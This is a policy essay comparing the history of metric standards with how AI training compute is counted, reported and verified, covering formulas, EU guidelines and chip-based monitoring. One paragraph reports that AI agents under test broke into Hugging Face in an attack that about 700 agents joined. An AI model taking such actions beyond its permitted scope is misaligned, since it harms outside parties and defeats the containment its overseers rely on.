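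Rivalry between countries may even help a little in reaching an agreement. Germany insisted on a neutral bureau because it didn't want its unit of length to depend on France, and France seems to have accepted one partly because Germany would otherwise have stayed out. An American regulator is unlikely to trust a Chinese agency's count of a Chinese training run, or the other way round, so both might prefer a body that neither controls. But France and Germany both wanted the metre to succeed, and it's much less clear that the United States and China both want a compute standard.

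A compute standard has the advantage of needing agreement from far fewer governments than the twenty that took part in 1875. If the United States and China agreed on a rule, other governments would have good reason to follow, much as Sweden and Norway followed France. Only a handful of manufacturers make the chips, so governments would also have few companies to deal with.

The lesson of 1884 is harder to apply to compute. Britain joined to get a service that the Bureau could refuse to provide. Anyone can use a counting rule once it is published, and no laboratory holds a master copy of the FLOP. A compute organisation could instead offer its members mutual recognition, so that each would accept figures checked in the others. That would save companies some work, but it would hardly persuade a government that objects to the whole idea to join.

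Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include a stronger inducement, export controls on AI chips, and one would also restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. If members could buy chips freely and outsiders couldn't, most countries would have an excellent reason to join. The inducement would be weakest for a country that could make its own chips. To countries left out, the controls would feel much more like an embargo than like being refused a calibration, which took away nothing Britain already had in 1884.

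Recent incidents have added to the demand for some kind of agreement on AI, though not obviously for a compute standard. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Such an attack gets more attention from ministers than a worn metre bar. But unlike the worn bar, which only a better standard of length could fix, the attack resulted from a failure in how OpenAI contained and supervised its agents. Knowing exactly how many operations had gone into training them would not have stopped it. Politicians who respond to such incidents are more likely to ask for tests of what models do and audits of the companies that run them.

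## Defining what is measured: length and training compute

In 1791 the French Academy of Sciences proposed a unit of length equal to one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, along the meridian through Paris. Two astronomers, Jean-Baptiste Delambre and Pierre Méchain, spent most of the next seven years surveying the part of that line between Dunkirk and Barcelona, about a tenth of the whole. The rest was calculated from an assumption about how flat the Earth is at the poles. That assumption was wrong, which is the main reason the platinum bar that France adopted as the metre in 1799 is about 0.2 millimetres too short. By modern measurements, the distance from the pole to the equator is about 10,002 kilometres, rather than the 10,000 implied by the definition.

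Geodesists knew of the error well before 1875, but they kept the bar. Correcting it would have changed every length already measured in metres, and the next survey would have given a slightly different size for the Earth. The metre became the length of the bar, and its later definitions have not referred to the meridian.

| From | Definition of the metre | Rough uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1799 | Length of a platinum bar in Paris | 1 part in 100,000 |
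| 1889 | Distance between two lines on a platinum-iridium bar, at the temperature of melting ice | 1 part in 10 million |
| 1960 | 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange light given off by krypton-86 | a few parts in a billion |
| 1983 | Distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second | about 1 part in 10 billion, later less |

The awkward numbers in the last two rows kept the old measurements valid. Before 1960 physicists had measured how many wavelengths fitted between the lines on the bar, and the General Conference (CGPM) chose the number that left the metre unchanged as far as anyone could tell. By the 1970s the best measurements of the speed of light were uncertain by about 1.2 metres per second, largely because the krypton metre was not precise enough. The CGPM therefore fixed the speed at the value it already recommended. Rounding it to 300,000,000 metres per second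 would have shortened the metre by 0.07%.

The kilogram followed the same course more slowly. Its French designers meant it to be the mass of a cubic decimetre of water, but the platinum cylinder of 1799 was about 0.003% too heavy. A platinum-iridium cylinder replaced it in 1889 and remained the definition for 130 years. That cylinder's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, so when its official copies drifted from it by some tens of micrograms, nobody could say which had changed. Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics that laboratories can use to work out a mass from electrical measurements. Before the change, the metrologists' committee on mass asked for at least three independent, agreeing experiments, each with an uncertainty of no more than 50 parts in a billion. The CGPM announced in 2011 that it intended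 to make the change and approved it in 2018, so keeping the old measurements valid took several years.

The CGPM accepted a small break in continuity when it redefined the litre. In 1901 it had defined the litre as the volume of a kilogram of water, which came to 1.000028 cubic decimetres because the kilogram standard was slightly heavier than a cubic decimetre of water. In 1964 it dropped that definition and made the litre another name for the cubic decimetre. Anyone with precise volumes in old litres had to correct them by 28 parts in a million, but the change was too small to matter in everyday trade.

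A definition can therefore start out arbitrary, or even mistaken, as long as each new version reproduces the old results closely enough for its users. Whether a definition of training compute can develop in the same way depends on how much a model's total changes when the counting rule changes.

### Counting from the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For most language models in which every parameter works on every token, a short formula gives the training compute:

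C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. Epoch AI's guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for two operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error. It needs two calculations at every layer, each about as large as the layer's forward pass. One shows how to change the layer's parameters, and the other finds the error to pass back to the previous layer. These add four operations, for a total of six per parameter per token.

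Even the count of two operations for the forward pass is a convention. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and some software counts the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two because chip makers do so when they state a chip's speed. Counting it as one would halve every total. Either convention would work if everyone used it, just as any agreed length would have worked for the metre.

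Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model released in 2024, makes a good example because Meta published unusually full figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the comparison of each token with the others in the same passage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) included attention and other details and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more than the formula gives. A rough calculation supports that difference. The ratio of attention's computation to the rest is roughly the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, which is 16,384 for Llama. Attention therefore adds about 4% in passages of 8,000 tokens and about two thirds in passages of 131,000 tokens. Only about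 5% of the training used the long passages, so the average is roughly 7%.

The short formula is therefore safe to use when passages are short relative to the model's width. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers include this condition, but compare passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, since any large model would pass that test. The difference will matter more as developers train on longer passages.

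### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data from memory or other chips.

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the number format Meta used. At that speed throughout, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta put utilisation at between 38% and 43%. At 40%, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the short formula gives.

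Attention accounts for nearly half of the gap, and lost time probably accounts for most of the rest. Meta's utilisation figures describe the chips while training was running, but the chip hours presumably include interruptions, such as restarts after a chip failed. Meta said that over one 54-day period the chips spent more than 90% of their time on effective training. Losing 8% of the time would lower the chip figure to 4.06 × 10^25 and close the gap.

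An outsider who knew only the chip hours would have to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models, which gives 3.3 × 10^25. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which gives 5.5 × 10^25. Every estimate for Llama lies between 10^25 and 10^26, so the choice doesn't affect its status under the existing thresholds. But Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, enough that the choice of method could determine whether many models cross a threshold.

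They recommend that developers report both figures, partly so that a regulator can look for discrepancies, and that the regulator then average the two. (The body of their report calls for the geometric mean and the annex for the harmonic mean, but when the figures differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the result by little more than 1%.) The check is weak, though, because of how developers usually calculate utilisation. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, which they work out from the model as in the first method, and divide by the chips' peak speed. When a developer puts that utilisation into the chip formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving tokens times operations per token. The two figures then agree automatically, even if the developer has misstated the size of the model. For an independent check, the utilisation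 has to come from the chips' counters or from someone else's estimate.

The choice of method also limits what a rule can exclude. Chip hours include everything that ran on the chips, so a developer who wanted to exclude one technique would have to run it on separate machines. Erben and colleagues still prefer the chip method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. The Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods but considers the model formula more precise and often preferable.

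The European Commission lets developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer could therefore follow this rule and still report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, which is just over the European threshold. A roadside speed meter with the same tolerance could show 50 km/h for a car doing 65.

### What a counting rule has to settle

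Both methods give a number of operations, but neither determines which operations count as the model's training compute. The most official answer so far is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. Erben and colleagues published their report the same year, writing for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, as outside experts who don't speak for the Commission.

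The Commission's general principle is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The two principles agree about ordinary training but differ when one model's output helps to train another, which is now a common way to build models.

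| Type of computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count equally | Count equally, with a possible exception | Count equally |
| Recomputed operations | Leave out | No separate rule | Leave out |
| Failed and experimental runs | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data | Count unless the data are public | Leave out if reusable | No rule |
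| A model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | Count, under the general principle | Count | No rule |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Leave out | Leave out | No rule |
| Merged models | Add the parts | Add the parts, but count a shared base once | Add the parts if trained further together |
| Parts idle for a given token | Leave out, by implication | Leave out | No rule |

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Developers can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits, and a chip typically does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers. All three sources count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues justify this by arguing that, for the same number of operations, precision makes little difference to how good the model is. Anyone using the chip method needs the chip's peak speed for the format used in training, or the answer will be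 wrong by a factor of two.

Erben and colleagues depart from equal counting in one case, BitNet, an experimental type of model that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations. They suggest that its factor might be as low as 0.16 instead of 6. They get this number by dividing 6 by a ratio of energy use, about 38, so it reflects energy rather than the number of operations. Under their own rule of equal counting, an operation that uses little energy should count as much as one that uses a lot. If BitNet-like models became common, regulators would have to choose between counting operations equally and weighting them by energy, and the totals could differ by a factor of about 38.

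**Recomputed operations.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, which raises the total by a third. The Commission and the Forum exclude the repeated operations because they don't improve the model. A chip's counters would include them, so a regulator who used the counters as an independent check should expect them to show up to a third more operations than an honest developer reports.

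The Commission, Erben and colleagues, and Epoch AI all agree with the Forum's rule of leaving out failed and experimental runs. The rule can exclude a lot of compute, but it is probably the only workable one, because an experiment can inform several later models and no one could say how much of its compute belonged to each.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many component networks and leave the rest idle. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the active parameters and 6.0 × 10^25 for all of them. The second figure is about eighteen times the first, and the European threshold of 10^25 lies between them.

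The chip method rules out the larger figure. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip hours. Even running without pause in the fast 8-bit format, its chips could have performed at most about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, a third of the larger figure. Erben and colleagues therefore count only active parameters. The European Commission did the same in a footnote to its consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). In its final guidelines, the Commission gives the short formula only for models without idle parts. It tells developers of other models to count the operations actually performed, which amounts to counting only active parameters.

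### Models that help to train other models

Synthetic data are training material that a model has generated. Under the Commission's rule, a developer must count the operations used to generate such data unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations for all 100, though it counts none of them if it abandons the whole experiment.

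Suppose a fifth of a model's training tokens are synthetic, a model of the same size generated them, and the developer kept one token in ten. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, so each token kept requires 20 operations per parameter. Averaged over all the training tokens, this adds 4 operations per parameter to the usual 6. A model that took 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train would then have a total of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule. The rule that Erben and colleagues propose would leave the total at 7 × 10^24 FLOP, because another developer could reuse the data.

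Erben and colleagues argue against counting synthetic data generation because synthetic data resemble data written by people, auditors could hardly tell which model produced a given text, and a company should not report more compute for making its data than for buying them. These are good practical reasons, but as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, the AI Act's preamble expressly lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, so the Commission had little freedom to exclude it. Oddly, the Commission's exemption for public data seems to let a developer lower its total by publishing the data.

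In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the developer trains it to do more of whatever succeeded. The attempts are forward passes, which add 2 operations to the usual 6 if the developer trains on every attempt, and more if it discards many. The extreme case in the report by Erben and colleagues is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so a rule that ignored the attempts would miss more than 99% of the compute.

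Erben and colleagues count the attempts because they depend on the model's current state. The Commission doesn't mention the attempts, but they contribute to the model's capabilities and fall under the Commission's general principle. The Commission excludes the training of any separate model that scores the attempts.

The Forum's principles don't mention reinforcement learning, an omission that would have mattered little when this step used little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one comparable step, training Llama 3.1 405B on example answers, took about 1% of the model's training compute. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, they put all training after the first stage at about 20%, more than they say they would have expected a year earlier. In July 2025 the developer xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the same scale as the first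 stage. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, but reinforcement learning on xAI's scale is well above that threshold.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the teacher's training. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the student 5 × 10^24, the student stays below the European threshold, although including the teacher's training would bring its total to 5.5 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues think it impossible to work out how much of the teacher's training ended up in the student. One teacher can also have many students, and including its training in each student's total would count the same operations repeatedly.

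Erben and colleagues would, however, count the operations that produce the teacher's answers, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to have the same effect. If the teacher is ten times the size of the student, producing the answers takes over three times as many operations as training the student on them. Erben and colleagues still list distillation among the questions that need more work.

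The two European documents differ most on models built out of existing ones. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, combined into one mixture of experts. The Commission would count the sum, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, 10^25 FLOP, because the combination can probably do little that the separate models could not. They concede that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute, and say that regulators might then have to switch to the sum. The Forum adds the models' compute together if the developer trains them further as one model, but counts them separately if they only work side by side, like a chatbot and the filter that screens its answers.

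When a model is modified, it can be unclear whether the count should start again. In its consultation draft of April 2025, the European Commission proposed that a developer's own modification would normally create a new model if it used more than about a third of the relevant threshold. Under the final guidelines, all of a developer's later training instead counts towards the same model, so the total rises with each update. If another company modifies the model, it takes on duties of its own when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

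### Changing the rule later

By late 2026, developers and regulators broadly agree on the two formulas, on equal counting and on leaving out failed experiments. They still lack a common rule for private synthetic data and for models built from other models, and the industry's principles don't cover reinforcement learning or distillation. They also differ on the precision required. The Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, while the Commission allows a margin of 30%.

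The Commission has published no new counting method that would close these gaps. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the threshold it describes for counting as such a model, 10^23 FLOP, is the one from July 2025. Official debate has focused more on the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26 FLOP.

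Thresholds are easy to move. Between April and July 2025 the Commission raised the lower one from 10^22 to 10^23, after deciding that some of the small research models it had used as examples were unrepresentative. This changed which models the rules covered without changing any model's compute total.

The Commission expects to revise its list of exclusions as technology develops, and a new counting rule would change the totals themselves. Compute differs most from length in this respect. When the CGPM changed the litre, one correction of 28 parts in a million converted every old volume into the new unit. No single factor could convert old compute totals, because a new rule on synthetic data would raise one model's total by two thirds and leave another's unchanged, depending on how each developer had trained its model.

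The old figures could remain usable if developers recorded compute separately for the first stage of training, reinforcement learning, generated data and any models they built on. A regulator could then apply a new rule to old models by adding up the entries that the rule covers. The Commission already asks developers to document their method and assumptions, so a standard breakdown would be a modest addition. Developers would have to start early, because one that has kept only a total may be unable to reconstruct the parts years later.

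## Checking that measurements agree

Two laboratories can use the same definition of the metre and still get different results when they measure the same object, because their instruments differ. In 1889 the members of the Metre Convention dealt with this by sharing out about thirty metre bars and forty kilogram cylinders of the same platinum-iridium alloy. The International Bureau (BIPM) had compared each of them with an international prototype, the one bar or cylinder that now defined the unit, and recorded the difference.

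In its declaration of 1889, the CGPM accepted national copies that differed from the international standards by up to 0.01 millimetres for the metre and 1 milligram for the kilogram. The Bureau could measure much smaller differences, and every copy came with its own correction. The main American kilogram, for instance, was 39 micrograms too light. A laboratory in Washington that allowed for those 39 micrograms would get the same answer as one in Berlin that applied the correction for its own copy.

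Temperature caused more trouble, because a metre bar of platinum-iridium grows by nearly 9 micrometres for every degree it warms. Comparing two bars to within a tenth of a micrometre requires knowing their temperatures to about a hundredth of a degree, and mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass could disagree by more than that. The CGPM therefore approved a temperature scale, based on a hydrogen thermometer, in the same declaration that approved the metre.

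The delegates drew lots for the copies, which was reasonable because the corrections made one copy about as useful as another. The United States drew metre bar 27, which the Bureau had compared with the international metre in 1888 (Fischer, *Treasure of the Past*). A special messenger took it across the Atlantic, and it was the American standard of length from 1893 to 1960 (Judson, 1963, *Weights and Measures Standards of the United States*).

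The international kilogram stayed at the Bureau with its official copies, two at first and eventually six. Opening the vault takes three keys with different holders, much as in the plan Johannes Bosscha presented in 1875.

### Why the copies took fourteen years

According to *The International Bureau of Weights and Measures 1875-1975* (Page and Vigoureux, 1975), the commission of 1872 decided that all the copies should come from a single melt. Bars of identical metal expand by the same amount when they warm up and probably age in the same way, so the differences in their lengths should stay constant.

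The French section's casting of 1874 failed this test, and the International Committee (CIPM) rejected it in 1877 because it contained iron and ruthenium. Minutes published by the BIPM show that the Committee had read the results of the chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, a member of the French section, and asked him to join the group examining the samples. The Committee could include someone from the body that had made the bars because he wanted good bars as much as anyone did.

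In 1879, Sainte-Claire Deville and Mascart described how George Matthey, of the London firm Johnson Matthey, had made a better ingot for a surveyors' rule. He melted purified platinum and iridium into five ingots, cut them into small pieces with a hydraulic press and remelted the pieces. Samples from every part of the final ingot had the same density and composition. Johnson Matthey also made the cylinder that became the international kilogram in 1879, and in 1882 it took on the main order, as UKMA's *First international prototypes* recounts. The forty national kilograms were ready in 1884, and the Bureau spent most of the next five years on comparisons.

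So about half of the fourteen years went on getting a suitable metal and the other half on making and comparing the copies. A standard for training compute would avoid the first half, since a counting rule needs no physical material. It would still need something like the second half, because people who have all accepted the same rule may get different results when they apply it.

### What the later comparisons found

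The Bureau called the national kilograms back for a general comparison in the 1940s and again between 1988 and 1992. By the second comparison, the copies had become on average about 50 micrograms heavier relative to the international kilogram, or 5 parts in 100 million over a century. Not every copy followed this trend. The main American cylinder was 39 micrograms light in 1889, 19 in 1948 and 39 again in 1989. A second American cylinder, which was used much more, went from 75 micrograms light to 106 over the same hundred years, probably because of wear.

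Some of the variation came from cleaning. The cylinders pick up dirt from the air, and cleaning removes 5 to 60 micrograms, depending mostly on how long it has been since the last cleaning. The Bureau rubbed its cylinders with a chamois leather soaked in ether and alcohol and then steamed them. The Americans used benzene, alcohol and steam, and other laboratories used their own methods until the Bureau published its findings in 1994. Differences in cleaning could therefore matter about as much as a century of drift. The equivalent for training compute is deciding how to treat things like synthetic data, but there the choice of procedure can change the answer by two thirds.

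Metrologists found the drift because countries sent their kilogram cylinders back to Paris for comparison and published the results. Countries had no reason to withhold them, since they gained nothing from a kilogram that was slightly light.

### The arrangement of 1999

The prototypes covered only length and mass, while industry also needed pressure, force, voltage and hundreds of other quantities. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015) describes the problem this had created by the 1980s. Many American regulators accepted an instrument only if its calibration could be traced to NIST. A foreign manufacturer had to pay for that calibration and wait for it, even if its own national institute was just as good, and NIST had more foreign customers than it wanted.

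NIST began signing separate agreements with the institutes of the larger trading nations. This couldn't continue for long, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of countries. Thirty-eight institutes would need 703 agreements, and small countries would wait longest for theirs. Europe's new system for accrediting commercial laboratories added to the pressure, since accreditors needed to know which national institutes they could rely on.

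The CIPM had noticed the trend in 1983 but was reluctant to intervene in what it saw as business between pairs of countries. The CGPM approved the principles of a common arrangement in 1995, and the directors of the national institutes went through a draft line by line in 1997. Some weren't used to foreigners reviewing their work and took a while to accept the idea. On 14 October 1999, the directors of 38 national institutes and representatives of two international organisations signed the arrangement.

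An institute that wants others to accept its certificates has to take part in comparisons, run an approved quality system and submit its claims to two rounds of review, first by institutes in its own region and then by those in other regions. The comparisons are the main check. Suppose ten laboratories weigh the same cylinder in turn, and the organisers set a reference value of 1 kilogram plus 12 micrograms. A laboratory that reported 1 kilogram plus 40 micrograms is 28 micrograms off. That result is acceptable if the uncertainty of the difference is 35 micrograms, but it points to an error if the uncertainty is only 15 micrograms.

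If the laboratory can't resolve the discrepancy, CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) gives it the choice of withdrawing the service from the common database or declaring a larger uncertainty for it. There is no fine, and the text states that the arrangement creates no binding obligations in national or international law. Its stated purpose is to "extend and consolidate pre-existing worldwide confidence in measurements". The signatories already largely trusted one another and wanted evidence they could show to regulators.

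Participation has grown since then. BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* listed 262 institutes in November 2026 (the BIPM's home page still gives 259), along with 1,290 of the main comparisons and 26,448 measurement services that had passed review. Most of the institutes are specialised laboratories that a country has designated for a field such as radiation or underwater sound, rather than national laboratories. Political rivalry has not kept countries out. BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* includes the national institutes of China, Iran and Cuba, and NIST takes part too.

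Getting services listed can be slow, though. Bangladesh joined the arrangement in March 2011 and had its first services listed in 2025, according to BIPM's *Milestone achieved by Tanzania and Bangladesh under the CIPM MRA* (2025). The arrangement itself took 16 years from the CIPM's first discussion to signature, and most fields took about four more to finish the first round of comparisons. The laboratories involved had already been comparing standards for a century and did not dispute the results. This 20-year timeline suggests that mutual recognition of compute reports may not come quickly, although compute is one quantity and the arrangement covers hundreds.

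### Why this doesn't carry over to a training run

All of this assumes that the parties want their measurements to agree. A national laboratory wants to know if its result is wrong, because its customers will otherwise get bad calibrations, but a company whose model is just over a legal threshold does not want to find out that its compute figure is too low.

The system also relies on transporting the thing to be measured, or a good stand-in for it. In 1984 American metrologists carried their two kilogram standards to Paris by hand, in the passenger cabins of separate flights. A training run is an event, so it can't be transported. Anyone with access to the finished model can count its parameters, but nobody can simply read off how many tokens it was trained on. That leaves the developer's records, which an inspector could check by repeating the whole run, at roughly the original cost, or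 selected parts of it.

Another problem is making sure that companies report all the relevant training runs. The metre had no similar problem, because a laboratory chooses which instruments to send for comparison and nobody objects if it leaves some out. With a compute threshold, an unreported run would matter more than a small error in a reported one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines how the European Union, the United States and Britain handle reports of training compute. In April 2026 all three relied on developers' own figures, and none had an independent technical means of checking that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. The United States had by then revoked its reporting rule, and Britain tests models by agreement with the developers, so the European Union is the main case where a legal duty depends on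 the figure.

Self-reporting has some value. Tax authorities depend on it heavily, but they can also compare a return with what banks and employers report. The nearest equivalent for compute would be information from cloud companies, electricity suppliers or the chips themselves. Ansari rated the readiness of twenty such mechanisms, and the table gives the ratings for the five used in monitoring.

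| Mechanism | What it shows | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Type of chip and hours of use | Usable now |
| Software that classifies the work | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if operators cooperate |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Electricity monitoring | Rough scale of the computing | Usable now for rough detection |
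| Operation counters secured in the chip | Number of operations | Needs research and development |

Only the last of these measures the quantity that the laws refer to, and it is the least ready. Billing records come closest among the others because they supply the chip hours for the second of the two calculation methods, but a developer that owns its data centre won't have them.

An electricity meter gives a less precise figure. Meta's 30.84 million chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B, at the chips' rated 700 watts, come to about 22 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who knew only the energy use and the type of chip could calculate that the chips had probably performed no more than about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is nearly three times the actual total. The inspector also couldn't tell from the meter alone whether the chips had been training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published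 study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to convince a suspicious foreign government. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If the firms started now, the rollout would finish between 2032 and 2034. AI may speed up the design work, but the rollout depends on how fast data centres replace their chips.

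### Six layers of checking

No single method is good enough, so most researchers propose combining several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out six largely independent layers of verification.

The first of the six layers is security features built into the chips, which could record what a chip has done and sign the record so that others can check where it came from. The next two use separate devices that inspectors attach to the equipment to monitor network traffic and physical signals such as power use. With these devices, neither side has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which would matter to China if the chips were American. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower protection, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

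Several layers of checks can catch violations that a single check would miss. If each of six checks missed a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But independence is a strong assumption, and this simple calculation also assumes that all six layers exist, when many of the technical ones haven't been built or seriously tested. The human layers could start sooner, but they are better at revealing that a company has hidden a large project than at establishing whether it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP or 1.1 × 10^25.

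The eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely on similar combinations. Seven include a register of where AI chips are, and seven, though not the same seven, include on-site inspectors. Only three call for rerunning parts of a declared training run, which is the closest of these checks to a laboratory repeating another's measurement. A chip register would start from limited data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched about 15% of the world's leading AI chips to particular data centres, although it looked only at large sites.

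Researchers have made more progress on recognising training when it happens. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including temperature, clock speed, power and memory use, taken once a second. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across different types of chip when operators were honest, but accuracy falls when an operator tries to mislead. The software didn't need access to the model or its data, so a company could allow the check without revealing much.

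Even with honest operators and 98.2% accuracy, many of the alarms would be false if training is rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training, and the software is wrong 1.8% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag nearly all of the 20 but also about 18 of the others, so almost half of the alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a question, but much less so if it leads one government to accuse another. The method also only identifies training, so someone would still have to count the operations.

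### A shared observatory

A 2026 proposal would create an Open Compute Verification Observatory, modelled partly on the International Bureau. Publicly funded computing clusters would publish readings from their chips, labelled with what the chips were doing at the time. Researchers could use these records to develop and compare verification methods, starting with ways to distinguish training a model from running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. Network monitoring, electromagnetic measurements and cryptographic checks could follow.

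It is practical to start with public clusters because leading AI companies probably won't publish the labels for their training runs, and individual researchers, who would publish them, don't have runs of the right size. The author suggests Switzerland, where the Alps cluster has more than 10,000 Nvidia processors and a public project used it to train Apertus, a model with open weights and training data. By the short formula, training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below the European threshold.

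The author's other model is Galmon, a network that reconstructs the orbits and clocks of Europe's Galileo navigation satellites from their signals and publishes any faults. Volunteers built it without a treaty, within about two months of the satellites' failure in July 2019.

But Galileo broadcasts its signals to everyone, and the European Union publishes their format. As the author points out, a data centre's readings stay inside unless the operator releases them. Also, nobody was trying to deceive the Galmon volunteers. The author's most serious objection is that a voluntary scheme would reveal only the activities of people nobody was worried about. It might even do harm if companies joined to look cooperative and governments then decided the scheme was enough. The author accepts that the observatory couldn't verify a treaty but defends it as a place to develop the methods and the habit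 of working together.

That defence seems right, and the early Bureau was useful for much the same reason. The observatory could also move closer to the 1999 arrangement by giving the complete records of one training run to ten groups of auditors, asking each to calculate the total compute under the same counting rule, and publishing the spread of results. The comparison would show how much of the gap between the two calculation methods disappears when everyone has full records and a written rule. It would need no inspectors or new chips, and American and Chinese groups could both take part because the records would already be public.

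### Whether compute can follow the metric order

With the metre, common measurement came before most of its uses. Laboratories compared their standards voluntarily and didn't need policing, but governments did police users such as shopkeepers, who gain from a kilogram that is slightly light. Inspectors can check shop scales with authority because they and the shopkeepers both accept the standard kilogram that the inspectors' weights are checked against.

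Companies measure their own training compute, much as shopkeepers weigh their own goods. The European Union set its compute threshold before there was an agreed way to check those measurements, so AI compute has already partly departed from the order the metric system followed, in which checking came first. That order could still be followed for the rule for counting compute, which willing laboratories could test on open models within a year or two, without waiting for the rest of the standard.

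It can't hold for the figures that decide whether a law or treaty applies to a company. Those need checking from the beginning, and how much checking they need depends on who has to be convinced. A government dealing with companies on its own territory can demand records, send auditors and punish false reports, so it could manage with billing data and imperfect software. Two rival governments have no such powers over each other. Ansari argues that they should aim for equipment that shows when someone has interfered with it, as nuclear inspectors do, since equipment that nobody can interfere with is probably unattainable. Even that aim depends on the least developed mechanisms, so a treaty that relied on exact compute figures would probably have to wait until the 2030s, while an agreement on how to count would not.

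## The bodies that keep a standard and change it

Developers keep changing how they train models, so whoever writes a counting rule for training compute will have to revise it every few years. An organisation has done this kind of work for the metre since 1875. It usually moves slowly, but in October 2026 its member governments voted to end the leap second eight years before their own deadline, after users made clear that they might not wait.

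### Who decides what

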